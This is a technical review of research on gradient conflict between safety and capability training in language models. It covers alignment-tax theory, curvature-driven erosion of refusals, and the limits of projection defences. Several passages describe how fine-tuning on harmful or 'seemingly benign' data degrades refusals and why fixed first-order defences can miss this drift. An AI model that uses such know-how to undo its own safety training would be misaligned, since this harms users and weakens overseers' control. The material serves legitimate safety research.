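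Most of the steady fall across the table, which resembles a dose–response relationship, follows from the two end values. The gradient on a mixture is the weighted average of the gradients on its parts, so its inner product with the safety gradient must change linearly with the harmful share. A straight line between 0.02 and −0.16 would pass through −0.025, −0.07 and −0.115. The measured values are slightly lower, which would happen if harmful examples produced longer gradients than sentiment examples.

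The harmful examples and the safety examples also came from the same source, an extended version of the BeaverTails dataset. The harmful examples train the model to comply with the kind of request that the safety examples train it to refuse, so conflict between them is unsurprising. Only the first value in the table concerns ordinary capability training, and it shows no conflict.

### How often the gradients conflict

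*NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) found more conflict on the same sentiment task without adding harmful examples. NeuronGuard is a fine-tuning method that spreads a model's safety behaviour over more of its neurons. With a Llama model, the inner product of the task and safety gradients was negative in "a large fraction of fine-tuning steps". The paper plots the cosine over training but doesn't give the percentage of steps where it was negative.

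Two unrelated gradients have a negative inner product, which counts as a conflict, about half the time. *CORD* (2026) trained a shopping agent by reinforcement learning and by imitating another model's outputs, and the two gradients conflicted in 1,322 of 2,741 batches, or 48.2 per cent. If each batch had an even chance of conflict, the rate over that many batches would usually fall within two points of 50 per cent, so the result is consistent with unrelated gradients. *Decouple before Integration* (2026) found a conflict ratio close to 0.5 throughout joint supervised and reinforcement training and interpreted it as persistent conflict, but unrelated gradients would produce the same ratio.

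Two gradients can conflict often even when they agree on average. In one setting in *Shaping Persistent Representations from Independent Interactions* (2026), which is not about safety, the mean cosine was 0.021 over 300 measurements, but 40.7 per cent of them were negative. A method that reacts to every negative inner product would have intervened in about two steps out of five, although the two objectives mostly helped each other. The frequent conflict that Gao and colleagues observed is therefore compatible with the slight average agreement that Yi and colleagues found on harmless data.

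### Preferences that fade without measured conflict

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest counter-evidence in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two sets of preferences, one after the other, using DPO and LoRA. During the second stage, they compared the current gradient with the gradient of the first objective on a fixed batch. They used four datasets and trained in both orders.

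The table gives the mean cosine and the accuracy on the first objective before and after the second stage. Accuracy is the share of answer pairs for which the model favours the better answer more strongly than the original model did, so it starts at 50 per cent.

| Dataset | First objective, then second | Mean cosine | Accuracy on first objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmless, then helpful | −0.004 | 67.0 → 61.4 |
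| HH-RLHF | Helpful, then harmless | −0.007 | 66.1 → 55.4 |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbose, then coherent | 0.000 | 86.1 → 80.1 |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherent, then verbose | −0.002 | 66.0 → 57.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless, then helpful | −0.003 | 95.6 → 95.9 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpful, then harmless | +0.028 | 67.3 → 57.4 |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction-following, then honest | +0.004 | 85.1 → 87.8 |
| UltraFeedback | Honest, then instruction-following | −0.001 | 82.4 → 84.1 |

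The cosine was close to zero in every run, while the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 10.7 points to a gain of 2.7. The run with the most positive cosine lost almost 10 points, but that run is ambiguous because the model's average preference for the more helpful answers grew stronger even as accuracy fell. Bhandari and colleagues concluded that direct opposition between gradients is probably not the main reason earlier preferences fade. They suggested drift, differences in training signal strength, and the absence of the earlier data as alternatives. They call their evidence suggestive because it covers only the LoRA parameters and five to eight measurements per run.

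They also checked whether the second stage reversed the first by comparing the adapter's movement during the second stage with its position after stage one (the adapter is the set of LoRA parameters). The two were nearly orthogonal, but this check is weak because the position after stage one mostly reflected random starting values rather than anything the model had learned. LoRA normally starts with random values in one of its two matrices and zeros in the other. For an adapter of this size, the usual random values alone have a length of about 48.9, and the adapters' lengths after stage one were between 48.8 and 49.4.

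### Chance and noise

Whether a cosine of −0.05 or −0.007 counts as conflict depends on the cosine expected between unrelated gradients. Two random vectors with n independent entries have an average cosine of zero, and individual values typically differ from zero by about 1/√n, the chance level. With one million parameters, the chance level is 0.001, so −0.05 is fifty times that in magnitude. Bhandari and colleagues trained 83.9 million parameters, which gives a chance level of about 0.0001, so their −0.007 is about sixty times the chance level in magnitude.

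Real gradients are not random in this sense, because many of their entries rise and fall together. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) found that the gradients of 200 harmful prompts in Llama-2-7B-Chat were concentrated in a few directions. If gradients varied equally along only 400 directions, the chance level would be 1/√400, or 0.05, and Yi and colleagues' value at a 25 per cent harmful share would be unremarkable.

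A baseline measured on the model itself is more reliable than the formula. *BPPO* (2026), which compares gradients from different answers to the same mathematics problem, divides each similarity by the average for answers to different problems. Such a baseline can also reveal conflict that doesn't come from competing objectives. In *GUPO* (2026), the gradients of different prompts in the same batch sometimes had negative cosines even though the model was training on a single objective. A safety study could measure conflict among safety batches and among task batches, then test whether conflict between the two types is greater. Repeated measurements also help. Yi and colleagues tracked the cosine through a training run with 25 per cent harmful data and found that it stayed negative throughout, which is better evidence against chance than any single value.

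Noise causes the opposite error by making real conflict look small. A gradient from a small batch is the sum of a signal, the gradient over all the data, and noise from the particular examples drawn. In a model with many parameters, the noise in one batch is usually almost orthogonal to the noise in another and to both signals. It adds little to the inner product but makes both vectors longer, so the cosine shrinks:

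measured cosine ≈ r_safe × r_task × true cosine

where r is the length of the signal divided by the length of the whole measured gradient. If r is one fifth for both gradients, a true cosine of −0.5 reads as 0.2 × 0.2 × (−0.5) = −0.02. Using a hundred times as many examples in each batch would cut the noise to a tenth of its length and raise r to about 0.9, and the same conflict would then read as −0.40.

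If r were one tenth, a true cosine of −0.5 would be measured as −0.005, which is within the range that Bhandari and colleagues found. Their near-zero values therefore don't rule out strong conflict. Averaging several cosines, as they did, reduces the scatter but doesn't reverse the shrinkage. Researchers can avoid the problem by averaging the gradients over many batches before computing the cosine, or by reporting the average inner product, which noise does not bias when the batches are independent. In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) train on helpfulness and harmlessness as separate DPO losses, and they call gradient directions "particularly noisy" in models of this size.

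The formula also limits how noisy Yi and colleagues' gradients can have been. A true cosine cannot be below −1, so a measured cosine of −0.16 requires the two values of r to multiply to at least 0.16, or 0.4 each if they are equal. Differences in noise could still explain part of the trend in their table, though not the change in sign. If harmful examples resemble one another more than sentiment examples do, their gradients contain relatively more signal, and the same angle would give a measured cosine further from zero.

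### Which loss stands for safety

Safety has no single loss function, and the choice of a substitute can determine whether conflict appears. The simplest substitute is the loss on refusal text. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, a 2026 paper that measures conflict separately in each attention head, takes its safety gradients only from harmful prompts, so they capture refusal but include no penalty for refusing harmless requests.

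Some of that gradient may reflect the wording of refusals more than the danger of the requests. A training step that makes "I'm sorry" a more likely opening could interfere with any task whose answers start differently. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* tested for this by pairing 200 harmless prompts with the same refusals it had used for harmful ones. The gradients of the harmful prompts were still more concentrated, so the shared wording was not the whole explanation. A study of gradient conflict could use the same control to check whether task gradients oppose refusals of harmful requests more than refusals of harmless ones.

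Training on preference pairs makes preferred answers more likely and rejected answers less likely. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separated these two effects and compared each with a reference gradient. For PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, one effect aligned with the reference gradient and the other opposed it. They largely canceled out, so the total was small even though neither part was. A near-zero cosine for a preference objective could result from the same kind of cancellation.

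The third option is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original safe model. Yi and colleagues prefer this loss for their training method, but it can't be used to measure conflict at the start of fine-tuning, when the two models are identical. The divergence is then at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is zero and its cosine with the task gradient is undefined.

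After one plain gradient step on the task, the parameters have moved by −η g_task. The gradient of the divergence is then approximately −η F g_task, where F is the Fisher information, a matrix that describes how strongly each direction in parameter space affects the model's outputs. Its inner product with the task gradient is

−η g_taskᵀ F g_task

which can never be positive. If the step changes the model's answers to the safety prompts at all, KL divergence registers a conflict, even if the answers have become safer. Yi and colleagues don't specify whether their table uses this loss or refusal text. The positive cosine they found for harmless data is easier to explain with refusal text.

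Gao and colleagues combine three terms: the loss on a fixed refusal, the same loss with the most safety-relevant neurons switched off, and the divergence between the model's outputs with and without those neurons. The second term trains the model to refuse even without those neurons, which is a new behaviour. Some of the conflict they observed may therefore be between the sentiment task and this new behaviour, rather than the safety behaviour the model already had.

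### Which parameters to include

Safety and task gradients can conflict in particular layers even when their cosine over the whole model is close to zero. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) avoids this problem by using only the 1,000 parameters that alignment training changed most within a given part of the model. It measures how closely the gradients of new training examples line up with the direction from the aligned model back to the pretrained one. In the final layer of a Qwen2.5 model, the cosine was 0.119 for examples with the largest gradients and 0.104 for those with medium-sized ones. In a Llama model the values were 0.104 and 0.102, and middle layers showed no effect.

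These values are much larger than those from whole adapters, but the chance level is also higher. With 1,000 parameters it is about 0.03, so 0.119 is roughly four times chance. Bhandari and colleagues' −0.007 is, in magnitude, sixty times chance.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared the gradients for 400 examples of insecure code with those for 400 similar examples that have an educational purpose, using a single matrix of more than 26 million entries in the final attention layer. It computed the cosine between the gradients for every pair of examples, then subtracted each column's average from the values in that column. The subtraction makes differences between groups easier to see, but it also makes some values negative whenever the cosines vary. A negative value therefore means less similar than average and does not by itself indicate conflict.

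When gradients are computed for LoRA parameters, the measured conflict also depends on how those parameters are scaled. LoRA represents the change to each weight matrix as a product of two smaller matrices, B and A. Doubling every entry of B and halving every entry of A leaves the model unchanged, but it doubles the gradient for A and halves the gradient for B. Suppose the A parameters contribute −1 to the inner product and the B parameters contribute +2, for a total of +1. After the rescaling, the contributions are −4 and +0.5, and the total is −3.5. The inner product can therefore change sign even though the model is the same. Bhandari and colleagues mention this sensitivity as a limitation of their adapter comparison, and it applies equally to cosines between LoRA gradients. Computing the gradients for the full weight matrices avoids the problem.

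The effect of model size is still largely unmeasured. The models in the *SafeGrad*, *NeuronGuard* and *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* measurements had between 4 and 8 billion parameters. Sun and colleagues trained models of up to 671 billion parameters, but their main results are benchmark scores rather than gradient cosines. Their method includes an efficient way to measure conflict at that scale. It calculates how quickly each reasoning example's loss would change if the parameters moved along the safety gradient. This rate equals the inner product of the example's gradient and the safety gradient, so the method doesn't need to store a separate gradient for every example.

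### When to measure

The sign of the cosine between two gradients can change within a single training run. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* found that, in DPO, the gradient from preferred answers aligned with the reference gradient early in training, and the gradient from rejected answers did so later. In one of its experiments, both signs reversed between steps 120 and 150, so a measurement at step 100 would have given the wrong sign for the rest of the run.

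The measured conflict also depends on the model's starting point. A model that already refuses reliably has a very low loss on refusal text, so its safety gradient is small and comes mostly from a few unusual prompts. As fine-tuning erodes the refusals, the loss rises and ordinary prompts begin to contribute most of the gradient. A cosine similarity measured before fine-tuning may therefore reflect different prompts from the ones on which the model later fails.

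### Raw gradients and the steps Adam takes

The first-order rule in its simplest form assumes each step goes directly against the gradient. But most language-model training uses the optimizer Adam or AdamW, a variant that also shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. Adam keeps running averages of recent gradients and of their squares. It moves each parameter by the first average divided by the square root of the second, so parameters with small gradients move almost as far as those with large ones.

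Adam's first step moves every parameter by nearly the same amount, using only the sign of each gradient entry. In the earlier two-parameter model, with g_safe = (3, 1) and g_task = (−1, 2), a plain gradient step on either objective harms the other by the same amount. With Adam, the first safety step follows (1, 1) instead of (3, 1). Its inner product with g_task is −1 + 2 = 1, so safety training now improves the task and there is no alignment tax. The first task step follows (−1, 1), and its inner product with g_safe is −3 + 1 = −2, so task training erodes safety more than it does with plain gradient steps.

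This also limits what projection can guarantee. *ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model on separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and uses PCGrad's rule when the gradients conflict. The paper notes that the first-order property of its projected update holds before regularization and the optimizer's own changes. Two orthogonal gradients may no longer be orthogonal after AdamW rescales the coordinates of one of them by different amounts.

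Researchers can measure how much an actual task step conflicts with safety training by saving the parameters before and after the step and taking the inner product of their difference with the safety gradient. They can also compute the change in safety loss over the step, which is simpler and includes the effects of curvature.

### Conflict and cause

For one small step, the first-order rule directly relates gradient conflict to damage. Over hundreds of steps, the same data can cause both conflict and unsafe behaviour, and the measured conflict may not explain how much the behaviour changes. In Yi and colleagues' experiments, adding harmful examples lowered the cosine and also taught the model harmful answers directly. After ordinary fine-tuning, the harmful-response rate was 51.0 per cent when a tenth of the data was harmful and 53.8 per cent when a quarter was. Almost all the damage was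 therefore already present at a tenth, where their table implies a cosine close to zero.

Fang and colleagues' results suggest that gradient conflict may not be the main problem when a model trains on helpfulness and safety together. Their method uses projection when the gradients conflict and reduces the influence of the longer gradient when they agree. When they tested the two parts separately, the adjustment for agreeing gradients produced more of the improvement. One objective can evidently dominate another even when their gradients agree, and cosine similarity cannot detect this because it ignores gradient length.

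A more demanding observational test would add up the predicted changes in safety loss over every training step taken and compare the total with the measured rise. A close match would show that first-order conflict accounts for the rise, though not necessarily for the change in refusals. A large gap would point to curvature or error in the estimated gradients. Showing that conflict causes the damage would still require experiments that remove the conflict.

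## What theory predicts from angles and curvature

Measured cosines between safety and task gradients are mostly close to zero, yet safety training has lowered some models' capability scores by tens of points and others' not at all. Theorists have tried to explain the damage using two geometric properties of a model. The angle between safety and capability might determine how much of one a developer must give up to get the other, and curvature might make a training run harmful even when its first step is harmless.

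### Young's tax rate

A language model turns each word fragment of its input into a vector of several thousand numbers, its internal representation. *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) builds a theory on these vectors rather than on the model's parameters. It assumes that models encode concepts as directions in the space of these vectors, with safety as a unit vector v. Each capability has its own unit vector c, the direction in which a small shift in the representation raises the model's score on that capability fastest. Safety training shifts the representation by δ, whose length cannot exceed a budget B. The budget stands for the penalty that RLHF and DPO use to keep a model close to its starting point. The safety gain is v · δ, and the change in a capability is c · δ.

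Young defines the tax rate as the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto the capability subspace, the space that all the capability directions span:

τ = ‖P v‖²

where P is the projection. The rate lies between 0 and 1, and for a single capability at an angle α to safety, it is cos² α.

To change that capability by Δ_C, the shift δ needs a component of exactly Δ_C along c. That leaves a length of √(B² − Δ_C²) to spend at right angles to c. Since v has a component of cos α along c and sin α at right angles to it, the largest possible safety gain is

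Δ_S = Δ_C cos α + sin α √(B² − Δ_C²).

This is Young's Pareto frontier. Setting Δ_C to zero gives B√(1 − τ), the safety a developer can gain at no cost in capability.

### What squaring removes

The table applies these formulas to two angles, with a budget of 1.

| Angle between safety and capability | Tax rate | Cost-free safety gain | Capability change from the pure safety step | Largest safety gain if capability must rise by 0.5 |
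|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.25 | 0.87 | +0.5 | 1.00 |
| 120° | 0.25 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 0.50 |

The tax rate is 0.25 at both 60 and 120 degrees because squaring the cosine discards its sign, which defines gradient conflict. At 60 degrees, the step that raises safety fastest also raises capability, so there is no conflict. At 120 degrees, the same kind of step lowers capability by half the budget.

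The frontier keeps the sign, as the last column shows, and so does a corollary on what Young calls a negative tax, in which improving a capability that points the same way as safety also adds to the safety gain. The formula gives Δ_S = Δ_C at zero degrees, so safety and capability rise together, and a one-for-one trade-off at 180 degrees. The tax rate is 1 at both angles, but Young writes that any safety gain at that rate requires a loss of capability, and describes an angle of zero as an unavoidable trade-off.

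The tax rate also differs from the amount of capability lost. A pure safety step changes capability by B cos α, a magnitude of B√τ. With a cosine of −0.1, the tax rate is only 0.01, but capability falls by a tenth of the budget. Avoiding that loss entirely would reduce the safety gain by only half a per cent. The tax rate is therefore closer to the share of safety gain given up to avoid a capability loss than to the loss itself. This is consistent with the arithmetic of PCGrad, in which removing mild conflict sacrifices little progress.

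Young hopes that developers will measure these directions before alignment training and predict which capabilities will suffer, and by how much. They would need the signed cosine to do this, because the overlap may well be large and harmless. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe and colleagues (2026) found that subspaces that amplify safe behaviour also amplify useful behaviour in five Llama and Qwen models. They concluded that safety is entangled with the model's general learning, which also casts doubt on the idea that safety has its own direction.

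Unsigned angles can support opposite predictions. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) relates forgetting to 1 − cos² of the angle between the subspaces of successive tasks, so forgetting grows as the tasks diverge, whereas Young's tax rate shrinks as safety and capability diverge. Similarity can help or hurt, depending on whether the two objectives favor movement the same way along the directions they share.

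The signs of the cosines do matter in Young's analysis of two safety objectives, such as harmlessness and helpfulness. If improving a capability helps one objective and hurts the other, Young proves that holding the capability fixed improves the trade-off between them. The proof measures each gain as a share of the maximum possible under the constraint. Suppose the two objectives are orthogonal and have cosines of 0.5 and −0.5 with reasoning ability. Holding reasoning fixed raises the largest equal gain in both objectives from 71 to 82 per cent of the maximum, but the maximum falls from 1 to 0.87, so the gain itself stays at 0.71. The constraint cannot make new combinations of gains possible, because it only removes options.

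Fixed angles also cannot explain why the choice of safety data matters so much. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, DirectRefusal reduced s1.1-32B's reasoning accuracy far more than SafeChain did, so the two datasets must have shifted the representation by different amounts or in different directions. Young's frontier describes the best possible shift, and there is no reason to expect ordinary fine-tuning to find it.

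### From representations to parameters

Gradient conflict is defined in parameter space, and the angle between two directions in representation space does not determine whether the corresponding gradients conflict. Suppose a representation has two coordinates, the safety direction is (1, 1) and the capability direction is (2, −1). Their inner product is 1, so moving along one improves the other. Suppose also that the model has two parameters, and that a unit increase in the first raises the first coordinate by one, while a unit increase in the second raises the second coordinate by two. The gradients in parameter space are then (1, 2) and (2, −2), whose inner product is −2. A gradient step on safety would therefore lower capability, even though the angle in Young's theory is acute.

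In a real model, the link between parameters and representations also varies across inputs. Young averages the shift over all inputs and notes that this suits benchmark scores but not adversarial prompts, where a rare input can matter more than the average. The theory also holds only near the starting model, because a large update can rotate the safety and capability directions.

### The effect of model width

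Models appear to store more features than their representations have dimensions by letting feature directions overlap slightly. Young divides the overlap between safety and capabilities into an intrinsic part, which comes from the data and would remain in an infinitely wide model, and a packing part, which comes from fitting many features into limited space. If m′ capabilities have no intrinsic overlap with safety and point in random directions in d dimensions, packing adds m′/d to the tax rate on average. For 100 such capabilities, that is 9.8 per cent at a width of 1,024 and 2.4 per cent at 4,096. If the number of capabilities grows as fast as the width, the packing part does not shrink.

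Young suggests persuasive writing as an example of intrinsic overlap, because anticipating a reader's beliefs and objections serves manipulation as well as honest argument. Young proposes testing the theory by measuring the tax rate for each task across a family of models, but does not run the test. A rate that falls as width increases would indicate packing, and one that levels off would indicate intrinsic overlap.

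Under the same assumptions, a random direction is as likely to have a positive cosine with the safety direction as a negative one, so a pure safety step would improve about half of these capabilities and harm the rest. The m′/d law predicts the amount of accidental overlap, but only about half of that overlap is a tax in the ordinary sense of lost capability.

There is some evidence that overlapping features move together. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues argue in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* that fine-tuning which amplifies one feature also strengthens nearby harmful features, and they tested this on several language models. Evidence on width is harder to find. Canale (2026) measured in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* how the effort needed to reach a fixed safety target changes across Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The effort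 hardly changed with size for truthfulness and grew more slowly than size for models' stated dispositions, while the results for sycophancy were unclear. These results do not test Young's law, which concerns lost capability rather than effort.

### Shared prompts and limited movement

Chen and colleagues derive bounds on the trade-off without using angles. They consider a developer who fine-tunes an aligned model on a new task and tries to protect its safety in one of two ways.

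The first is to minimize the task loss plus λ times the loss on some safety data, which is scalarization under another name. The original safety data may be unavailable, so the developer uses a substitute. Chen and colleagues prove that the remaining safety gap is at most of order 1/λ, plus terms that grow with the difference between the substitute and the original. The capability gap, meaning the excess of the model's task loss over the lowest achievable, is at most

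λ Σ D(x) KL(μ_safe(x) | μ_task(x)).

The sum covers only prompts x that occur in both datasets. D(x) is how often x occurs in the safety data, and the KL divergence measures how much the desired answers in the two datasets differ.

If the datasets share no prompts, the sum is empty and the best solution loses no capability. This result assumes that the model can represent the desired answers to every prompt. Such a model can learn both to refuse dangerous requests and to solve equations, and sharing parameters between the two tasks makes it no worse at either by the end of training. Gradients may conflict during training, but this does not affect the final model. In this theory, capability is lost only when the same prompt has different desired answers in the datasets.

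Chen and colleagues tested these ideas on Llama-2-7B. They first trained it on Orca, a set of general instructions with answers by GPT-4, and treated this as the alignment stage. When they used the Alpaca dataset as a substitute for Orca, it protected the alignment loss better with answers by GPT-4 than with answers by an older model to the same prompts. Fine-tuning on code edits, which have little in common with Orca's prompts, gave the smallest capability gap. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, whose prompts resemble Orca's, gave a larger one. Both results are in the direction the theory predicts, but the capability bound counts only identical prompts, while the experiment compared datasets on similar topics. And since Orca consists of general instructions, its loss is a weak measure of how well the model refuses harmful requests.

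The second way to protect safety is to keep the parameters within a distance ε of the aligned model. The safety gap can then grow by at most Lε, where L is the steepest slope of the safety loss in that neighbourhood. Chen and colleagues also guarantee a minimum improvement on the task of ‖g‖²/(2L′), where g is the task gradient at the start and L′ is an upper bound on the curvature of the task loss. This improvement comes from one gradient step of length ‖g‖/L′, so the guarantee can hold only if ε allows a step that long. In their experiments, the distance limit kept the safety gap small but left a larger capability gap than training on both losses did.

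A distance limit treats all directions alike, so it restricts harmless updates as much as harmful ones. *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* reports that models which moved similar distances could differ widely in how well they kept their broader abilities. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, prove that small movements alone do not prevent side effects. When a model learns a few new examples by minimizing squared error, its outputs on other inputs must change by at least an amount proportional to

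(overlap)² × (average squared change on the new examples).

The overlap measures how strongly the parameter directions used by the new examples also affect the other inputs. The two results are compatible because a tight enough limit does protect safety, but where the overlap is large, that limit also stops the model from learning the new examples. Awasthi and colleagues confirmed their prediction in linear and simple non-linear models. Like the tax rate, their overlap has no sign, so both improvements and losses on other inputs count as side effects.

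### How curvature creates conflict

Springer and colleagues (2026) examined how safety can erode when the first task gradient does not touch it. They assume that the aligned model already gives ideal answers to safety prompts, so the safety loss is at its minimum. Their theory then requires three conditions, which together they call the alignment instability condition:

- Safety is sensitive to only a few directions in parameter space, along which the Fisher information is large.
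- The first task gradient is nearly orthogonal to those directions.
- The curvature of the task loss turns later gradients toward them.

A model with two parameters, x and y, shows how this works. Let the losses be

L_task = −y − cxy and L_safe = λx²/2

with both parameters starting at zero. Safety depends only on x, and λ determines how sharply. The task gradient is (−cy, −1 − cx), which equals (0, −1) at the start. The first step therefore changes only y and leaves safety intact. But once y is positive, raising x also lowers the task loss, so training begins to move x as well.

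With very small steps, x grows at the rate cy and y grows at the rate 1 + cx. Early in training y is about t, where t is the training time (the number of steps times the step size). So x grows at a rate of about ct and reaches

x ≈ ct²/2,

which makes the safety loss

L_safe ≈ λc²t⁴/8.

Doubling the training time multiplies the safety loss by sixteen. If the first gradient had pointed partly along x, x would have grown in proportion to t and the safety loss in proportion to t², so doubling the time would have multiplied the loss by four.

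Near the minimum, the safety loss is half the squared distance moved, with each direction weighted by its Fisher information. Springer and colleagues prove a general theorem of the same form as the example, in which this weighted distance grows at least as fast as γt²/2, apart from a small term for any initial overlap and terms of order t³. The coupling γ measures how strongly curvature turns the task gradient toward the sensitive directions, and it equals c√λ in the example.

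The first part of this calculation has good support. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Batra, Karuturi and colleagues used the same Fisher-weighted formula to predict the loss of alignment in LLaMA-3-8B over 30 tasks, and it explained 99 per cent of the variation. Their formula takes the parameter change as given. They also derive a law in which alignment loss grows with the square of the number of successive adaptations, as it does when each adaptation moves the model equally far along the sensitive directions. Fourth-power growth requires that movement to accelerate.

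### Why the starting cosine says little

In the example, the safety gradient is (λx, 0), which is zero at the start. Its inner product with the task gradient is therefore zero there for every value of c, so the inner product can't be used to distinguish a task that will destroy safety from one that will leave it unchanged. The cosine is undefined because the safety gradient has zero length.

Conflict appears as soon as x moves. With c = 1, the cosine is −0.10 at t = 0.1 and −0.42 at t = 0.5. If the steps are small, the first-order changes over the whole run add up to the full safety loss. The damage therefore still comes from gradient conflict, which training itself created.

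A real model's safety gradient is never exactly zero, but in a model that refuses reliably, it is too small for its direction to mean much. The theory therefore predicts that, before fine-tuning, the cosine between the safety gradient and the task gradient will be near zero for both dangerous and harmless tasks.

At a minimum of the safety loss, moving x in either direction does damage. An unsigned measure is reasonable there because the damage depends on how far the task moves the model along x, not on which way. The same reasoning could apply to the alignment tax, although Springer and colleagues study only safety erosion. A model that has finished training on reasoning has a small reasoning gradient when safety training begins, so a cosine measured then would have the same weakness.

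### A gap in the fourth-power law

The proof that extends the result beyond such simple examples is incomplete. It replaces the safety loss with a quadratic approximation, whose error can grow as the cube of the distance moved. That distance grows in proportion to t, so the error can be of order t³, which for small t is larger than the t⁴ damage the proof is meant to establish. The example avoids this error because its safety loss is exactly quadratic.

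A small change to the example shows that the gap matters. Let the safety loss be

L_safe = λ(x − cy²/2)²/2.

At the start, this loss has the same curvature as before, and the task loss is unchanged, so all three conditions hold with the same coupling. But the perfectly safe settings now form the curve x = cy²/2 instead of the line x = 0, and task training follows this curve almost exactly. The safety loss grows only as λc⁶t⁸/128. With c and λ equal to 1, it is about 0.00003 at t = 0.5, compared with 0.008 in the original example.

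In an appendix, Springer and colleagues allow for changing sensitivities and add the requirement that the coupling outweigh the rotation of the sensitive directions. By their estimate of that rotation, the second example does not meet this requirement. The three conditions at the starting point therefore do not guarantee fourth-power damage, and a developer applying the law would also need to know how the sensitive directions rotate during training.

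### Whether defences can detect the drift

Springer and colleagues argue that defences based on first-order information are fundamentally insufficient, because they protect only against what is visible at the start. The two examples let us check this claim against particular defences. A fixed projection removes the x component from every task update, since x is the sensitive direction at the start. A recomputed projection compares the task gradient with the current safety gradient at every step and removes any conflict, as PCGrad does.

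| Safety loss | No defence | Fixed projection | Recomputed projection, very small steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| λx²/2 | λc²t⁴/8 | 0 | close to 0 |
| λ(x − cy²/2)²/2 | λc⁶t⁸/128 | λc²t⁴/8 | close to 0 |

In the first example, the fixed projection prevents all the damage because it removes the component along x that curvature keeps adding to the task gradient. The drift theorem covers ordinary gradient descent, not runs that project every update. In the second example, the fixed projection holds x at zero while the safe value of x rises, causing the fourth-power damage that undefended training avoids.

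A fixed projection thus fails when the sensitive directions rotate, but curvature of the task loss alone does not make it fail. How much these directions rotate in language models is an open question. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* reports that fine-tuned models preserve the geometric structure of their loss on harmful content, which would favour fixed defences. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) measures how the largest Fisher eigenvalues for refusals change after harmless fine-tuning, which captures changes in sharpness but not in direction.

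The recomputed projection works in both examples because it responds to conflict as it appears. In the first example, with a step size of η, x drifts to cη² on the second step and then stays there. Springer and colleagues say that projections could keep working if the developer continuously updated them. Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Springer, later stated the conclusion more narrowly, writing that static first-order protection "can fail".

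Recomputing gradients has practical limits. Near a safety optimum, the safety gradient from one batch may be mostly noise, and Hsieh and colleagues showed that projecting against noise in a very large parameter space removes almost nothing. *PLATE* (2026) raises a similar problem for protected subspaces. Researchers must estimate these from limited data, so any projection is only approximately orthogonal to the directions that matter. A defence could therefore miss the start of the drift and react only after safety has begun to erode. Because this is a measurement problem, better estimates can reduce it.

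### What the experiments tested

Springer and colleagues first checked whether safety depends on only a few parameter directions. They computed gradients on 100 safe answers from the BeaverTails dataset, randomly projected them to 4,096 dimensions, and built a Fisher matrix for each weight matrix in the model. The eigenvalues fell off steeply, but a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues, so the sample size guaranteed much of this concentration. The steep fall among the largest eigenvalues is better evidence that safety depends on few directions.

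They then fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Three of the datasets were ordinary tasks. Three others, which they called "seemingly benign", were risky financial advice, bad medical advice, and 100 Alpaca examples that earlier researchers had selected because they damage safety. The seventh contained openly harmful answers. An AI judge rated each model's responses to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5.

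| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, full | LLaMA-3.2-3B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | LLaMA-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, random examples | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| School mathematics | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, selected examples | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
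| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

Two of the 28 fine-tuned models scored marginally safer than before fine-tuning, although Springer and colleagues describe the loss of safety as unavoidable. Fine-tuning on school mathematics severely damaged the Qwen model's safety but did little or no damage to the LLaMA model's, so the danger of a dataset depends on the model as well as on its content.

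To explain the differences, they calculated an overlap score, which is the squared size of the weight change, with each direction weighted by its Fisher information. In full fine-tuning, the score separated the ordinary datasets from the harmful ones and from the seemingly benign ones, except for the selected Alpaca examples. With LoRA, the score was not clearly related to harmfulness, which they attribute to new directions that LoRA introduces into the weights.

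This is evidence that movement along sensitive directions accompanies the loss of safety, at least in full fine-tuning. The experiments do not test the role of curvature, because the overlap score omits the coupling γ, which would have taken too much computation, and they did not measure the safety loss over training time to check for a fourth power. The score also requires the finished weight change, so a developer can compute it only after fine-tuning, when they could test the model's refusals directly.

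Some of the evidence that Springer and colleagues cite also fits the law poorly. In earlier experiments on harmless data, refusals fell sharply within the first five steps of runs lasting fewer than 100. A fourth-power curve over 100 steps would have reached less than 0.001 per cent of its final value by step five. The refusal rate need not change in proportion to the safety loss, but such an early drop suggests that the task gradient overlapped with the sensitive directions from the start. Springer and colleagues also cite models that stay safe for some time and then fail quickly, and these fit the law better.

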